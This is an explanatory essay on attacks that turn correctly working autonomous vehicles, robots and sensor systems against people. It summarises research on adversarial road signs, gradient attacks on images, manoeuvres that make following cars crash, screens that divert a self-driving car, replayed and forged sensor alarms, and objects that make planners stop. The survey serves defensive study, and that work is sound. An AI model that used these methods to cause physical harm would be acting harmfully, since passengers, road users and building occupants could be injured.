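# Safety engineering against attackers who exploit correct AI behaviour to cause physical harm

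## What does it mean to cause harm through a system that works correctly?

Safety engineering aims to keep machines from hurting people. It developed around accidents caused by faults such as stuck valves, failed sensors and programming errors, which engineers try to find in advance or whose damage they try to limit. An attacker who understands the machine may not need a fault, because he can set up a situation in which the machine does what its designers intended and someone is hurt as a result. The problem concerns cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft, robots, medical devices and chemical plants, in which computers sense and control a physical process.

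In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding through San Francisco with two other passengers in a Waymo driverless taxi. A man crossed the street in front of the car, doubled back, punched the windows and tried to lift the vehicle. He shouted that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. Waymo's cars do not move when a person is close by, Erin Griffith explained in The New York Times that March, so this one stayed where it was. The passengers rang the police and Waymo's support line, and Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone stood next to it. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer the man on, which distracted him. When he stepped back far enough, the car drove off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

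Nobody has reported a fault in the car. Its sensors detected a person who was really there, and its software applied the rule for people close by. To Fulop, the man seemed overcome by anger, and he may never have thought about the rule that kept the car from moving. Someone who used the rule deliberately would need no more equipment than he had. The problem is not limited to taxis. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and their learning methods, points out that robots can injure people even when every motion goes as commanded.

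### Safety, security and failure

ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety principles, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Security means protection against people who intend damage. Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both, and Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, argues that this makes them lose track of a real difference. Zhao adopts a distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings and security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao admits that this is not a complete definition, and the San Francisco attack fits it badly. The attacker was part of the surroundings, but the people in danger were passengers, and the car's way of protecting pedestrians kept them there.

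Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the line by intent instead. They assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security, which would make the San Francisco attack a security problem. Yet they define a secure system as one that withstands attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, and the man touched neither data nor algorithms. One could say that he attacked the car's operation by holding it in place, but the weakness he used was a safety feature that was working correctly.

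*Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, says that a system delivers correct service when it does what people intend it to do, and calls any departure from this a service failure. A failure can occur because the system does not comply with its specification, which is the description of its function, or because the specification described that function inadequately. Correct behaviour is a narrower idea than correct service. It means that the system's behaviour matches its specification, given the inputs it received. A system can therefore behave correctly and still fail to do what people intend, if its specification left something out.

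A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013), who teaches hazard analysis, adds that analysts should consider the worst conditions. A parked car with people in it is ordinary, but it becomes dangerous when a violent man is outside and the car cannot leave. Griffith reports no injury from the January attack, so it seems to have created a hazard without causing harm, though Fulop believed the man would have broken through had he kept hitting one window. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* records a similar attack that May, in which two men smashed the windows and the passenger reported a possible cut from the glass.

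The car stayed still because of a safety response, an action that a machine takes to prevent or limit harm. The usual safety responses are braking, shutting down and giving way.

### Four routes to harm

An attacker can use a machine to hurt someone by taking over its software or the wiring that carries its commands. Lin and colleagues give the example of a hijacked car, where a security breach leads to a crash. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of how cyber-physical systems withstand faults and attacks, describes one method, in which the attacker injects steering or braking messages into the CAN bus, the internal network that links a car's control units.

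An attacker can also leave the software unaltered and feed a component signals or images that misrepresent the world. *Systemization of Knowledge* lists counterfeit satellite-navigation signals and interference with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The interference can make the sensor detect obstacles that don't exist or miss real ones. A doctored road sign can also mislead a car, and it requires less equipment. For *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove production cars past doctored signs, ten times per car. In 97 per cent of runs, the car's display showed the sign the researchers wanted, such as a speed limit of 5 km/h.

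That rate is high, but a run counted as a success if the car recognised the false sign, whether or not it slowed down. Other cars have been harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial vehicles. Some worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than expected. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember signs by location.

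A third possibility is to create real circumstances that draw a predictable response, as in the San Francisco attack. A man standing at the bumper is a valid input even if he stands there on purpose, because he really is there. A test for forged signals would therefore not reject it.

Finally, the attacker can make permitted requests whose combination is dangerous. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) imagine a hospital robot that is carrying medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water too. The robot's scheduler fits the errand in before the delivery. The robot has a safety filter, software that alters commands on their way to the motors to keep it out of unsafe states. It would have reached the patient without trouble if it had gone straight there, but the detour leaves it in a position where the filter can no longer prevent a collision. Bao and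 colleagues also produced collisions by inserting tasks this way in simulation and on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot.

Taking over the software is a conventional break-in, which ordinary computer security tries to stop with passwords, encryption and signed updates. Once a break-in succeeds, the machine no longer runs as its makers specified, so it is hardly behaving correctly. Safety engineers have to think differently about attacks that leave the maker's software intact and use false inputs, arranged circumstances or dangerous combinations of requests.

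Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, draw a different distinction, between misuse of a robot's intended capabilities and attacks on its technical systems. They count false inputs as attacks, along with stolen sensor data and unauthorised commands. Misuse, in their account, ranges from testing whether a robot will do something mildly unsafe to trying to use it as a weapon. Much of that misuse involves an instruction that is objectionable by itself, which a robot could in principle learn to refuse, whereas the request for a glass of water gives it no reason to refuse.

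### Correct at which level?

Whether a machine behaved correctly depends on how much of it one examines. A self-driving car has, roughly, a perception component, which turns sensor data into a description of the road, and a planner, which uses that description to choose a speed and a path. Suppose a doctored sign leads perception to report a limit of 5 km/h on a fast road, and the car brakes hard. Perception made an error, but the planner kept to the limit it received, and an engineer who tested the planner alone would pass it. The car as a whole behaved incorrectly, because its makers meant it to follow real signs.

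The same thing happens without an attacker. Thomas (2024) describes a spacecraft lander whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer received a touchdown signal while the craft was still in the air. The computer's process model, the picture of the world that a controller acts on, now placed the craft on the ground, so the computer disabled the thrusters and the lander crashed. Switching off the thrusters is the right command for a craft that has landed. Because of cases like this, Leveson assumes in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. The handbook teaches System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts.

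The blocked car is a harder case than the lander because its internal picture was true. Its perception system correctly detected a person close by, and its planner held the car still, as its rule required. The car did what Waymo had designed it to do. The error, if it was one, is apparent only from the situation outside the car, where an attacker was at the window and the police were still on their way.

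Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same pattern in robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash and then blocked emergency crews. Each car lowered its own risk of collision but raised the risk that someone else would wait too long for help. They think the field's vocabulary makes such cases easy to miss. ISO 26262, a leading standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, ties the word "hazard" to malfunctioning behaviour, so it rests on the assumption that a car working exactly as designed will be safe.

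Whether the hospital robot even behaved correctly is debatable. At each instant, its filter calculates a command that satisfies the filter's equations. But the filter considers only the current step, and its guarantee holds only if someone has chosen settings that suit the task and the room. With the wrong settings, the filter can satisfy its equations while the robot moves towards a collision. The filter then behaved correctly if its specification is the set of equations, but not if its specification is the guarantee that the robot will not hit anyone.

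### Is this only a bad specification?

An attacker can create dangerous circumstances on purpose and keep them going, which distinguishes this problem from an ordinary specification defect. An engineer may still object that it doesn't need a subject of its own, because a specification that lets a stranger pin three people in a car is a bad one and the remedy is to write a better one. Existing work supports the objection. Avizienis and colleagues already count an inadequate specification among the causes of failure, and ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, calls this defect "insufficiency of specification". Leveson's work on accidents without failures is also well known.

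The objection mostly succeeds against the hospital robot case. Nobody benefits from a safety filter with the wrong settings for the room it works in. The obvious fix is better settings, but Bao and colleagues say that no general method exists for finding them.

The attack showed that the car's rule of staying still when people are close is bad in the sense that it sometimes permits harm, but not in the sense that a better rule was available. People who come close to a stopped taxi without hostile intent may be looking at their phones, loading shopping or chasing a child, and the car cannot be sure where they will step next. Waiting unnecessarily delays the passengers by a minute, whereas moving too soon could seriously injure someone. Staying still is therefore very likely the best available rule when the people nearby mean no harm.

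Waymo's safety record lends this some support, though less than it first appears. Griffith reports company data showing 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers have over the same distance in the cities where Waymo operates. The figure comes from Waymo, reflects everything the cars do and not just this one rule, and covers only crashes, so it leaves out six minutes under attack. It still gives an idea of how much safety could be lost if the cars became less cautious around people.

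Griffith remarks that a taxi driver faced with the attacker would have driven away because he understood the shouting. A car that copied him would have to recognise hostility and then accept some chance of running a person over. SFist, a San Francisco news site, asked whether the car should have tried to get away even if that meant hitting the attacker or a pedestrian. Whenever the software mistook a harmless person for a hostile one, it would endanger someone whom the present rule protects. The specification is probably inadequate by the definition of Avizienis and colleagues, but one can accept that without having a better one.

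A rule that is best on average still needs further defence. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, and they expect that some of the people affected would find it unacceptable. They would rather treat safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, one of which is low total risk. On that view, a robotaxi might have to satisfy both "do not drive at people" and "do not hold passengers where someone is attacking them". These constraints almost never conflict among ordinary pedestrians, but they did for six minutes in San Francisco when a man attacked with his fists, and the car had a rule for only one of them.

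## What can the attacker control, and how is that written down?

Before engineers can test a car against an attacker, they have to write a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The threat model limits what the tests can find. For example, a team that assumes attackers only tamper with road signs has no reason to test how the car responds when someone stands at the bumper and punches the windows.

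Much of the vocabulary comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as the perception software in self-driving cars. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies these attacks in its report AI 100-2 (2025).

### Goal, knowledge, capability and stage

NIST treats generative systems, which produce text or images, separately from predictive ones, which classify inputs or estimate numbers. A car's pedestrian detector is predictive. An attacker can poison a predictive system during training by corrupting the model or its training data. After deployment, the attacker can mount an evasion attack by altering an input so that the model produces a wrong output.

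NIST sorts attackers' goals into three types. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, he makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the outputs he wants. In a privacy compromise, he extracts restricted information about the model or its training data.

In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a "black-box" attack, he knows little or nothing about the model's internals but can submit inputs and see the outputs. "Gray-box" attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the values the model learned. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

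NIST also lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, its labels, the model, the model's source code or the inputs the model receives after deployment, or may only be able to query the model.

The man who blocked the taxi in San Francisco fits parts of NIST's scheme. He acted after deployment, he knew only what he could see of the software's behaviour from the pavement, and he denied three people the ride they had paid for, which resembles an availability breakdown. His capability is harder to classify, because NIST describes control over a deployed model's inputs as adding perturbations to samples, and he perturbed nothing. NIST also restricts the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, but a hand-written rule against moving near people would have kept the car in place just as well. None of the three attacker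 goals is to hurt someone, and the scheme includes injury only as a consequence of lost service or wrong outputs.

Other classifications have different strengths but leave much the same gap. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticise NIST's categories for overlapping, so that model poisoning appears under three separate identifiers. They instead sort attacks by technique into eleven types, of which evasion comes closest to the San Francisco case. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), researchers at Intel, start from the things worth protecting, such as a model's inputs or its training data, and ask how much an attacker can do to each. They distinguish an attacker who can change an input arbitrarily from one who can only contribute to it. They had software in mind, but the distinction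 also applies on a street, where a pedestrian can add one real object to what a car's sensors detect but cannot change the rest.

### Attacks that change an image slightly

Most of the mathematics of evasion concerns a much narrower attacker. Let x be an image that a model classifies correctly, written as a list of pixel values. The attacker may replace it with x + δ, where δ lists the change to each pixel, as long as the size of δ is at most some small number ε:

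‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes the images available to the attacker as a ball of radius ε around the original image. The attacker searches the ball for the image that best deceives the model. The subscript p in ‖δ‖_p specifies how to measure the size of δ, the change to the image. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and with p = 0, it is the number of pixels that changed.

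An attacker who knows the model's internals can find a good δ quickly. He computes the gradient, which tells him for every pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the model's error. Then he moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, where g measures the model's error. Each pixel changes only slightly, but an image has thousands of pixels, and all the changes push the error in the same direction. A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

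The small-perturbation threat model became popular partly because it lets researchers measure attacks and defences numerically. They can attack a set of test images and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They can then use these counts to compare defences such as adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels.

It describes physical attackers poorly, because they change objects, and a camera they do not control turns those objects into pixels. NIST points out that their changes have to survive different distances, angles and lighting. The best-known physical attacks were therefore plainly visible. They used patterned spectacle frames to fool face recognition and black and white stickers to fool a road-sign classifier.

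These measures of size are also a poor guide to what people notice. Hardly anyone will see that a photograph has shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images the change is large by any of these measures. Two altered images can also be equally far from the original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

For attacks that exploit correct behaviour, the more serious problem is that δ changes the model's input but not the correct label. A stop sign in a slightly altered image is still a stop sign, so the attacker succeeds only if the model mislabels it. The attack on the passengers in San Francisco did not depend on such an error, so a better classifier would not have helped them.

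### Would a real attacker bother?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) surveyed dozens of papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and cited security as the reason. They could not find a convincing example of a real-world attacker who would have to keep changes too small to notice.

They found many attackers with looser constraints. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but he can crop the picture visibly because his viewers don't mind. A banned person who wants to walk past face-recognition cameras can wear any disguise that won't make the guards suspicious. A spammer can create an image from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief with a stolen phone can hold up anything that unlocks it.

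In the best-known example discussed by Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars run through it and crash. Researchers often used this scenario to justify their work. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign down or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs down, so designers already have to make cars cope with missing ones. A classifier that resists subtle alterations but recognises fewer ordinary signs is therefore not obviously safer.

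The same reasoning led them to describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary input that the model gets wrong. Every model that makes errors is vulnerable to this, and several of the defences they reviewed had increased the error rate.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried some crude attacks. A leading defence for recognising handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that kept to its rules, which let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team kept the digits legible but changed the background as much as they liked, the defence failed completely. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, they typically needed about six tries to cause an error.

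The work on handwritten digits assumes that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. It adds that if he has an easier way to reach his goal, the analysis may be missing something important about the system's security. This applies directly to cars. When an attacker knocks over a sign, the camera receives a valid input and correctly reports no standing sign, so there is no labelling error.

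Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of its argument in a separate subsection. He thought that a designer can learn little about attackers from the number of mistakes a model makes on ordinary images, and that it matters more whether an attacker can find a mistake easily, repeat it at will and use it against many different models. A rare error that an attacker can produce on demand may be worse than a common one that the attacker can't predict. Goodfellow also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always present or never present. The paper reproduces an earlier comparison in which one hardened model justified its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. In a footnote, Goodfellow defended the study of small perturbations as basic research that might help security later.

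Later evidence mostly favours Gilmer and colleagues on what attackers do, including two cases reported by NIST that can be explained without gradients. In the first, researchers studied a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that collect people's passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. The study would have missed really skilful attacks, because those would have left the detector confident. In the second case, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get past a face-recognition service in a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

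Goodfellow's point about repeatability is also correct, and it matters more for machines that behave correctly. When every car in a fleet follows the same safety rule, the rule is easy to discover and its effect is highly repeatable.

### Attackers who can only act

An attacker with no access to the victim's data can still choose what the victim sees if both are in the same place. Adam Gleave and colleagues studied this in *Adversarial Policies* (2020), using simulated humanoids that play against each other. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. Each follows a policy, which is the rule an agent has learned for choosing its next action. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it. The blocker could change what the runner observed only by moving its own body, not by editing the runner's observations.

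The blocker learned to collapse on the ground in strange postures instead of blocking, and the runner often fell over without being touched. Runners that could not see what the blocker was doing coped better. The runner's observations were accurate, but it had practised against opponents that stood up and fought, so it had no experience of one twitching on the floor.

It is unclear whether the runner behaved correctly, because nobody had written down what it should do near an opponent who lies down. Attackers in other work also use ordinary means. PlanFuzz, a testing tool, looks for roadside objects that make a self-driving car stop needlessly, and Bao and colleagues used a permitted errand to attack their humanoid. The attacker can also be another driver on a motorway.

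### Making other cars crash

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) simulates four cars in a line on a straight road where heavy traffic prevents lane changes. The attacker drives the first car. The other three use adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed on an open road and otherwise keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The attacker can accelerate and brake freely but cannot reverse. He wants the cars behind him to crash into each other without hitting him.

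Each follower measures the gap in front of it and the speed of the next car. When it is following, it calculates its acceleration roughly like this:

acceleration = K₁ × (gap − set gap) + K₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

K₁ and K₂ are constants that set how strongly a following car reacts. It speeds up if it has dropped too far back or the car ahead is faster, and brakes in the opposite cases. The attack does not give it any false readings.

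The researchers wrote the attacker's goal in metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. They numbered the attacker 0 and the followers 1, 2 and 3. Let φ₀ mean that the attacker and car 1 are farther apart than a safe distance. Let φ₁ mean the same for cars 1 and 2, and φ₂ for cars 2 and 3. The goal is then:

ψ = F(¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂) ∧ Gφ₀

F stands for "eventually", G for "always", ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and". The formula is true when at least one pair of followers gets too close at some moment and the attacker keeps a safe gap behind him at every moment. Ordinary safety testing would look for any collision, but here a run in which the attacker gets hit counts as a failed attack, no matter how badly everyone else is harmed.

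The researchers gave each run a score called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfied the formula and negative if it did not. The further the score is from zero, the larger the margin. They used this score because a true-or-false result would be of little help in a search, as every failed manoeuvre would look the same.

In the standard calculation, the score for the statement "the gap is more than 5 metres" at any moment is the gap minus 5. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score in the run, because one lapse makes the statement false, and "eventually" takes the highest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

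Suppose the safe distance is 5 metres and a trial manoeuvre brings cars 1 and 2 to within 7 metres of each other and cars 2 and 3 to within 5.5. The first pair scores −2 and the second −0.5, and the crash half of the formula takes the higher score, −0.5. If the closest car 1 came to the attacker was 9 metres, the other half scores +4. The whole run gets the lower of the two halves, −0.5, so the attacker missed his goal by half a metre. A manoeuvre that scores −0.2 would be an improvement, and one that scores above zero would succeed. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write at one point that the attacker minimises this score, but their equations maximise it, as his goal requires.

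The computer repeatedly picks a manoeuvre, simulates it, scores the result and uses the score to pick the next one. It cannot follow a gradient, as an attacker can with an image, because the score does not vary smoothly with the attacker's use of the pedals. The researchers compared two methods that do not need a gradient. Bayesian optimisation estimates statistically how untried manoeuvres would score and tests a promising one. The cross-entropy method draws manoeuvres from a probability distribution and gradually shifts it towards those that scored well. Both methods need a simulation of the victims' controller, so a real attacker would need a copy or a good imitation of that controller.

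### What the simulations found

The experiments ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In the first set, the attacker had to follow one of two fixed patterns of acceleration and braking, and the search adjusted only details such as timing and strength. Across both patterns and both search methods, the attacker caused 778 crashes between other cars while avoiding a collision himself. Most happened when the following cars were set to keep a gap of 5 to 7 metres. Relative speeds at impact averaged about 6 to 9 km/h, and the highest was 25 km/h.

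Shorter gaps did not help the attacker, because car 1 then ran into him. In one series of 100 runs at each distance, car 1 hit him every time at a set gap of 4 metres but only nine times at 5 metres. Gaps that short were dangerous for everyone. An attacker who did not care about his own safety would have a different formula and probably a different preferred distance.

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues report that the fixed patterns produced no collisions at set gaps of 14 metres or more. That figure needs some caution, because they describe the experiment as testing gaps of 2 to 9 metres.

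In the second set, the attacker could choose any sequence of throttle and brake commands, making a new choice every few seconds with a smooth transition in between. The researchers varied the set gap from 3 to 15 metres and the target speed from 20 to 30 metres per second. They also compared attacks on cars pulling away from rest with attacks on cars already travelling steadily. Successful manoeuvres generally combined hard braking with strong acceleration, which opened a space that the followers sped up to close. Most crashes occurred at set gaps of 7 to 9 metres, and the attacker did worst at 11 metres or more.

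Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 crashes from rest and 1,840 in steady traffic, against 369 and 869 for the cross-entropy method. The researchers also give percentages for each speed, but these are shares of the crashes found, not success rates. For attacks from rest, for example, 41 per cent of the crashes (654 of 1,594) happened at 30 metres per second. Even a true success rate would reflect the search more than a driver's chances on a real road, because a good search spends most of its runs near manoeuvres that already work.

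The distances matter more than the counts. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, covers 7 metres in about a third of a second. The longest gap in these experiments, 15 metres, lasts three-quarters of a second at that speed and half a second at 30 metres per second. Drivers commonly learn to leave two seconds. The followers also used a fairly simple controller, built by the researchers, that kept the same distance at every speed. The results therefore show that tight convoys with such a controller are vulnerable, but provide little evidence about a commercial car with a longer gap. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues recommend larger gaps and suggest controllers that adjust the distance to the speed.

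A malicious driver can also make human drivers crash, but Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues give two reasons why automated cars are different. An attacker can repeat a manoeuvre that works on a large scale with predictable results. He can also be confident that the cars he has tested will not hit him, whereas a human driver might well rear-end him.

The first reason is stronger. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker must commit first, but a carmaker usually has to commit before the attacker does. It puts thousands of cars with the same software on the road, where an attacker can study them at leisure. The second reason holds only where the attacker knows the followers' settings well. In the simulations, a one-metre difference in the set gap determined whether the attacker almost always escaped or was always hit.

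### Diverting a car with pictures

An attacker can also use a lead car to show false input to the car behind. Sun, Li and colleagues built JackZebra, a system described in *Beyond Crash* (2026), in which the attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car with a screen on the back of his own. The screen shows patterns that make the victim's driving model steer left, right or straight on. A rear-facing camera records how the victim's car responds, and the system changes the pattern if the car has not turned enough. The attacker wants the car to drive normally, obey the traffic rules and take its passenger to a place the attacker has chosen, without crashing.

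Sun and colleagues define their threat model more explicitly than *D4+* does. The attacker never sees the route the victim's car has planned or what its software is calculating. In the gray-box version, he has the car's trained model or one that behaves similarly, which Sun and colleagues think he could obtain by knowing the car's make and model. That is a strong assumption, because knowing the make and model does not give him the software. In the black-box version, he prepares his patterns on a different model and relies on their working on the victim's too.

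Sun and colleagues tested two driving models in CARLA on 39 routes each, and each model reached the attacker's destination on 34. Success fell as the journeys grew longer, from 25 of 26 attempts with one junction to 20 of 26 with three, because the car kept trying to return to its own route. Some failures came from the simulator crashing. In a separate test on one route, heavy rain or a low sun hid or discoloured the patterns enough to spoil the attack in three of 14 combinations of weather and light. The black-box patterns also worked well, but the models in that test were closely related and used the same type of image-processing network.

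The physical evidence is more limited. The researchers used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, and programmed the victim car to drive straight ahead. A pattern meant to turn it left changed its steering angle by about 20 degrees on average. This shows that a displayed image can steer a real camera-guided vehicle, but the researchers did not divert a full-sized car to a new destination.

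Both attackers drive in front of their victims, but a defender would have to look for different things. JackZebra's victim leaves its planned route because of a pattern that has nothing to do with the road, so a comparison with the route or with a sensor that cannot detect pictures could reveal the error. The followers in *D4+* make no such error, and adding a radar to every car would confirm that the leader really was braking.

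## How can a protective response be turned against people?

A car that brakes because the car ahead has braked is following a protective rule. Designers build many such rules into machines. Most make the machine do something normally safer than carrying on when a sensor signals possible danger. For example, a building's doors unlock when a detector senses smoke, so that people can get out, and pumps stop when the tank they feed is nearly full.

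An attacker can turn a protective response against people by learning which sign triggers it, then producing that sign when the danger the designers had in mind is absent and the response itself would cause harm. For example, if a building's doors unlock when the fire alarm sounds, a burglar could set off the alarm to get in.

Rules of this kind are easy to exploit because a sensor detects signs of danger, such as smoke, rather than the danger itself. Smoke is good evidence of fire as long as nobody is making it on purpose. Designers also tend to set the threshold low, since a missed fire usually does far more harm than a false alarm. This works well for accidental fires, but it also lets an attacker trigger the response with less effort.

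When an attacker triggers a safety response, the response itself causes the harm. Disabling a response harms people only if a hazard also arises, so the attacker has to cause one or wait. The Stuxnet worm took this second approach, faking sensor signals so that industrial safety mechanisms stayed inactive in real emergencies. The two attacks also call for different tests, because lighting a test fire will reveal that an alarm has been disabled but not that anyone can set it off.

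### False alarms in homes and factories

Mosenia, a computer engineer at Princeton, and three co-authors treated false triggering as its own class of attack in *DISASTER* (Mosenia, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2017). The title stands for "dedicated intelligent security attacks on sensor-triggered emergency responses", their name for these attacks. Mosenia's doctoral dissertation, *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things* (2017), describes the same work at length.

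The researchers targeted home and industrial automation systems, in which wireless sensors report to a base station that decides whether there is an emergency. They examined 70 sensors on sale from ten manufacturers. They reviewed the documentation of 62 and attacked the other eight, which were three smoke detectors, two motion detectors, a door sensor and two sensors that measure the liquid level in a tank.

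All 70 had at least one weakness in how they communicated. Many sent messages without encryption. Many also left out the time of sending, so the base station could not tell a new message from a recording of an old one. Some systems relied on default passwords that their owners never changed, and some sensors identified themselves with a very short code. The six home sensors the researchers attacked had codes of four or eight bits, which allow at most 256 possibilities, and a program that tried them all found every code in under five seconds.

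The base stations for all six home sensors accepted recorded messages that the researchers replayed. Messages the researchers forged also worked, from 75 to 85 metres away. The researchers set off one tank system's emergency alarm in less than ten seconds and could reach the other system from 250 metres.

Mosenia describes two further design flaws that better encryption would not remove. First, many systems rely on a single type of sensor, so an attacker has only one kind of evidence to fake. Second, safety responses sometimes give up more security than they need to, as when a fire alarm unlocks every door in a building. Mosenia imagines a house whose owner later installs an air conditioner that people can reach from outside. An attacker could use it to let smoke into the house. The smoke detector would correctly detect the smoke, and its encrypted message would reach the base station unaltered.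 The base station would then unlock the doors.

The possible harm depends on the response. If an attacker makes an insulin pump respond as if the patient's blood sugar were low when it is normal or high, the pump stops delivering insulin and blood sugar can rise to a life-threatening level. Some industrial fire systems flood an enclosed space with gas to smother the flames, and accidental releases of carbon dioxide have killed people in such spaces. A halted plant also loses money, and Mosenia cites an estimate of 68,000 dollars a day for one idle unit at an average-sized refinery on the US Gulf Coast. By repeatedly triggering false alarms, an attacker may also persuade the owner that the system is faulty, and the owner may then switch it off.

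The experiments only triggered alarms and emergency responses in the equipment under test. The researchers did not attack an insulin pump or release any gas, so they have strong evidence that people could trigger these systems but much weaker evidence about how often anyone would get hurt.

People have also set off emergency systems outside the laboratory. The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that a hacker activated 156 emergency sirens in Dallas in April 2017. The sirens sounded for more than an hour and a half, waking residents and making some fear a disaster.

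### Stopping a car without standing in its way

The attacks on home and factory sensors mostly used forged messages. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) instead considered an attacker who can only add ordinary things to the surroundings of a self-driving car, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles, a pedestrian or a car he drives himself. He must also leave the victim's path clear, because a car is right to stop for a box in its way.

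PlanFuzz is a tool for testing the behavioural planner, the part of driving software that decides whether to continue, stop or change lanes. Its developers expected planners to be too cautious, because a single fatal crash can ruin a company, whereas an unnecessary stop rarely makes the news. The tool searches for arrangements of objects that make a planner abandon its task for no good reason.

The difficulty was to define "no good reason". A collision is easy for a testing program to recognise, but no document lists every situation in which a car ought to keep going. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote planning invariants, which are statements that should hold however the attacker arranges his objects. Each invariant names a driving scenario, restricts the objects so that none of them justifies giving up, and says what the car should do. For a car following its lane, the invariant has this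 form:

(for every object x in O, C(x) is true) → ¬Stop

O is the set of objects around the car, the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The condition C(x) depends on the type of object. A box or parked bicycle must be completely off the road. A pedestrian must also be off the road and, if walking, show no intention of entering the car's lane. Another vehicle must be following the car or keeping to a path that does not affect it. If all the objects meet their conditions and the car still stops, the planner has violated the invariant. Wan and colleagues based the conditions on common driving norms, including those in a driver's handbook, and covered eight scenarios, such as changing lanes and crossing a junction.

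PlanFuzz generates objects at random and moves any that break the conditions to a nearby position that satisfies them. It then runs the planner, keeps the arrangements that came closest to a violation and varies them further. The search in *D4+* could use distances between cars, which change gradually, to measure how close it was to a crash. But a planner's output often stays the same until it suddenly switches from "go" to "stop", so PlanFuzz measures how close the numbers inside the planner's code are to the point where the decision changes.

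One of the discoveries shows how this works. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, kept a margin of 0.4 metres from every stationary object. Suppose there are objects just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 metres wide. Apollo subtracts the margin on each side:

2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The software used a car width of 2.11 metres, so it treated the empty lane as blocked and stopped the car. The difference between the lane's usable width and the car's width, 21 centimetres in this case, guides PlanFuzz's search. If the objects were farther from the lane, the usable width would be greater, and PlanFuzz could calculate how much more that width would have to shrink before the car stopped.

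PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities in three planners from two versions of Apollo and from Autoware, another open-source system. Some made the car stop in a clear lane. Others made it wait at a junction for parked bicycles, as if they were traffic that had arrived first, or give up a lane change because of a car behind it. Eight could prevent the car from reaching its destination, seven of them by making it stop permanently, and the ninth caused an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each one. A general-purpose testing tool, which varied the planner's inputs without using the invariants or the distance measure, found none in 24 hours.

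One of the nine was probably a programming mistake, and Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to overly cautious margins and rules. They gave the planners the exact position and type of every object, so perception errors did not contribute. The planner therefore behaved correctly, in the narrow sense, in those eight cases.

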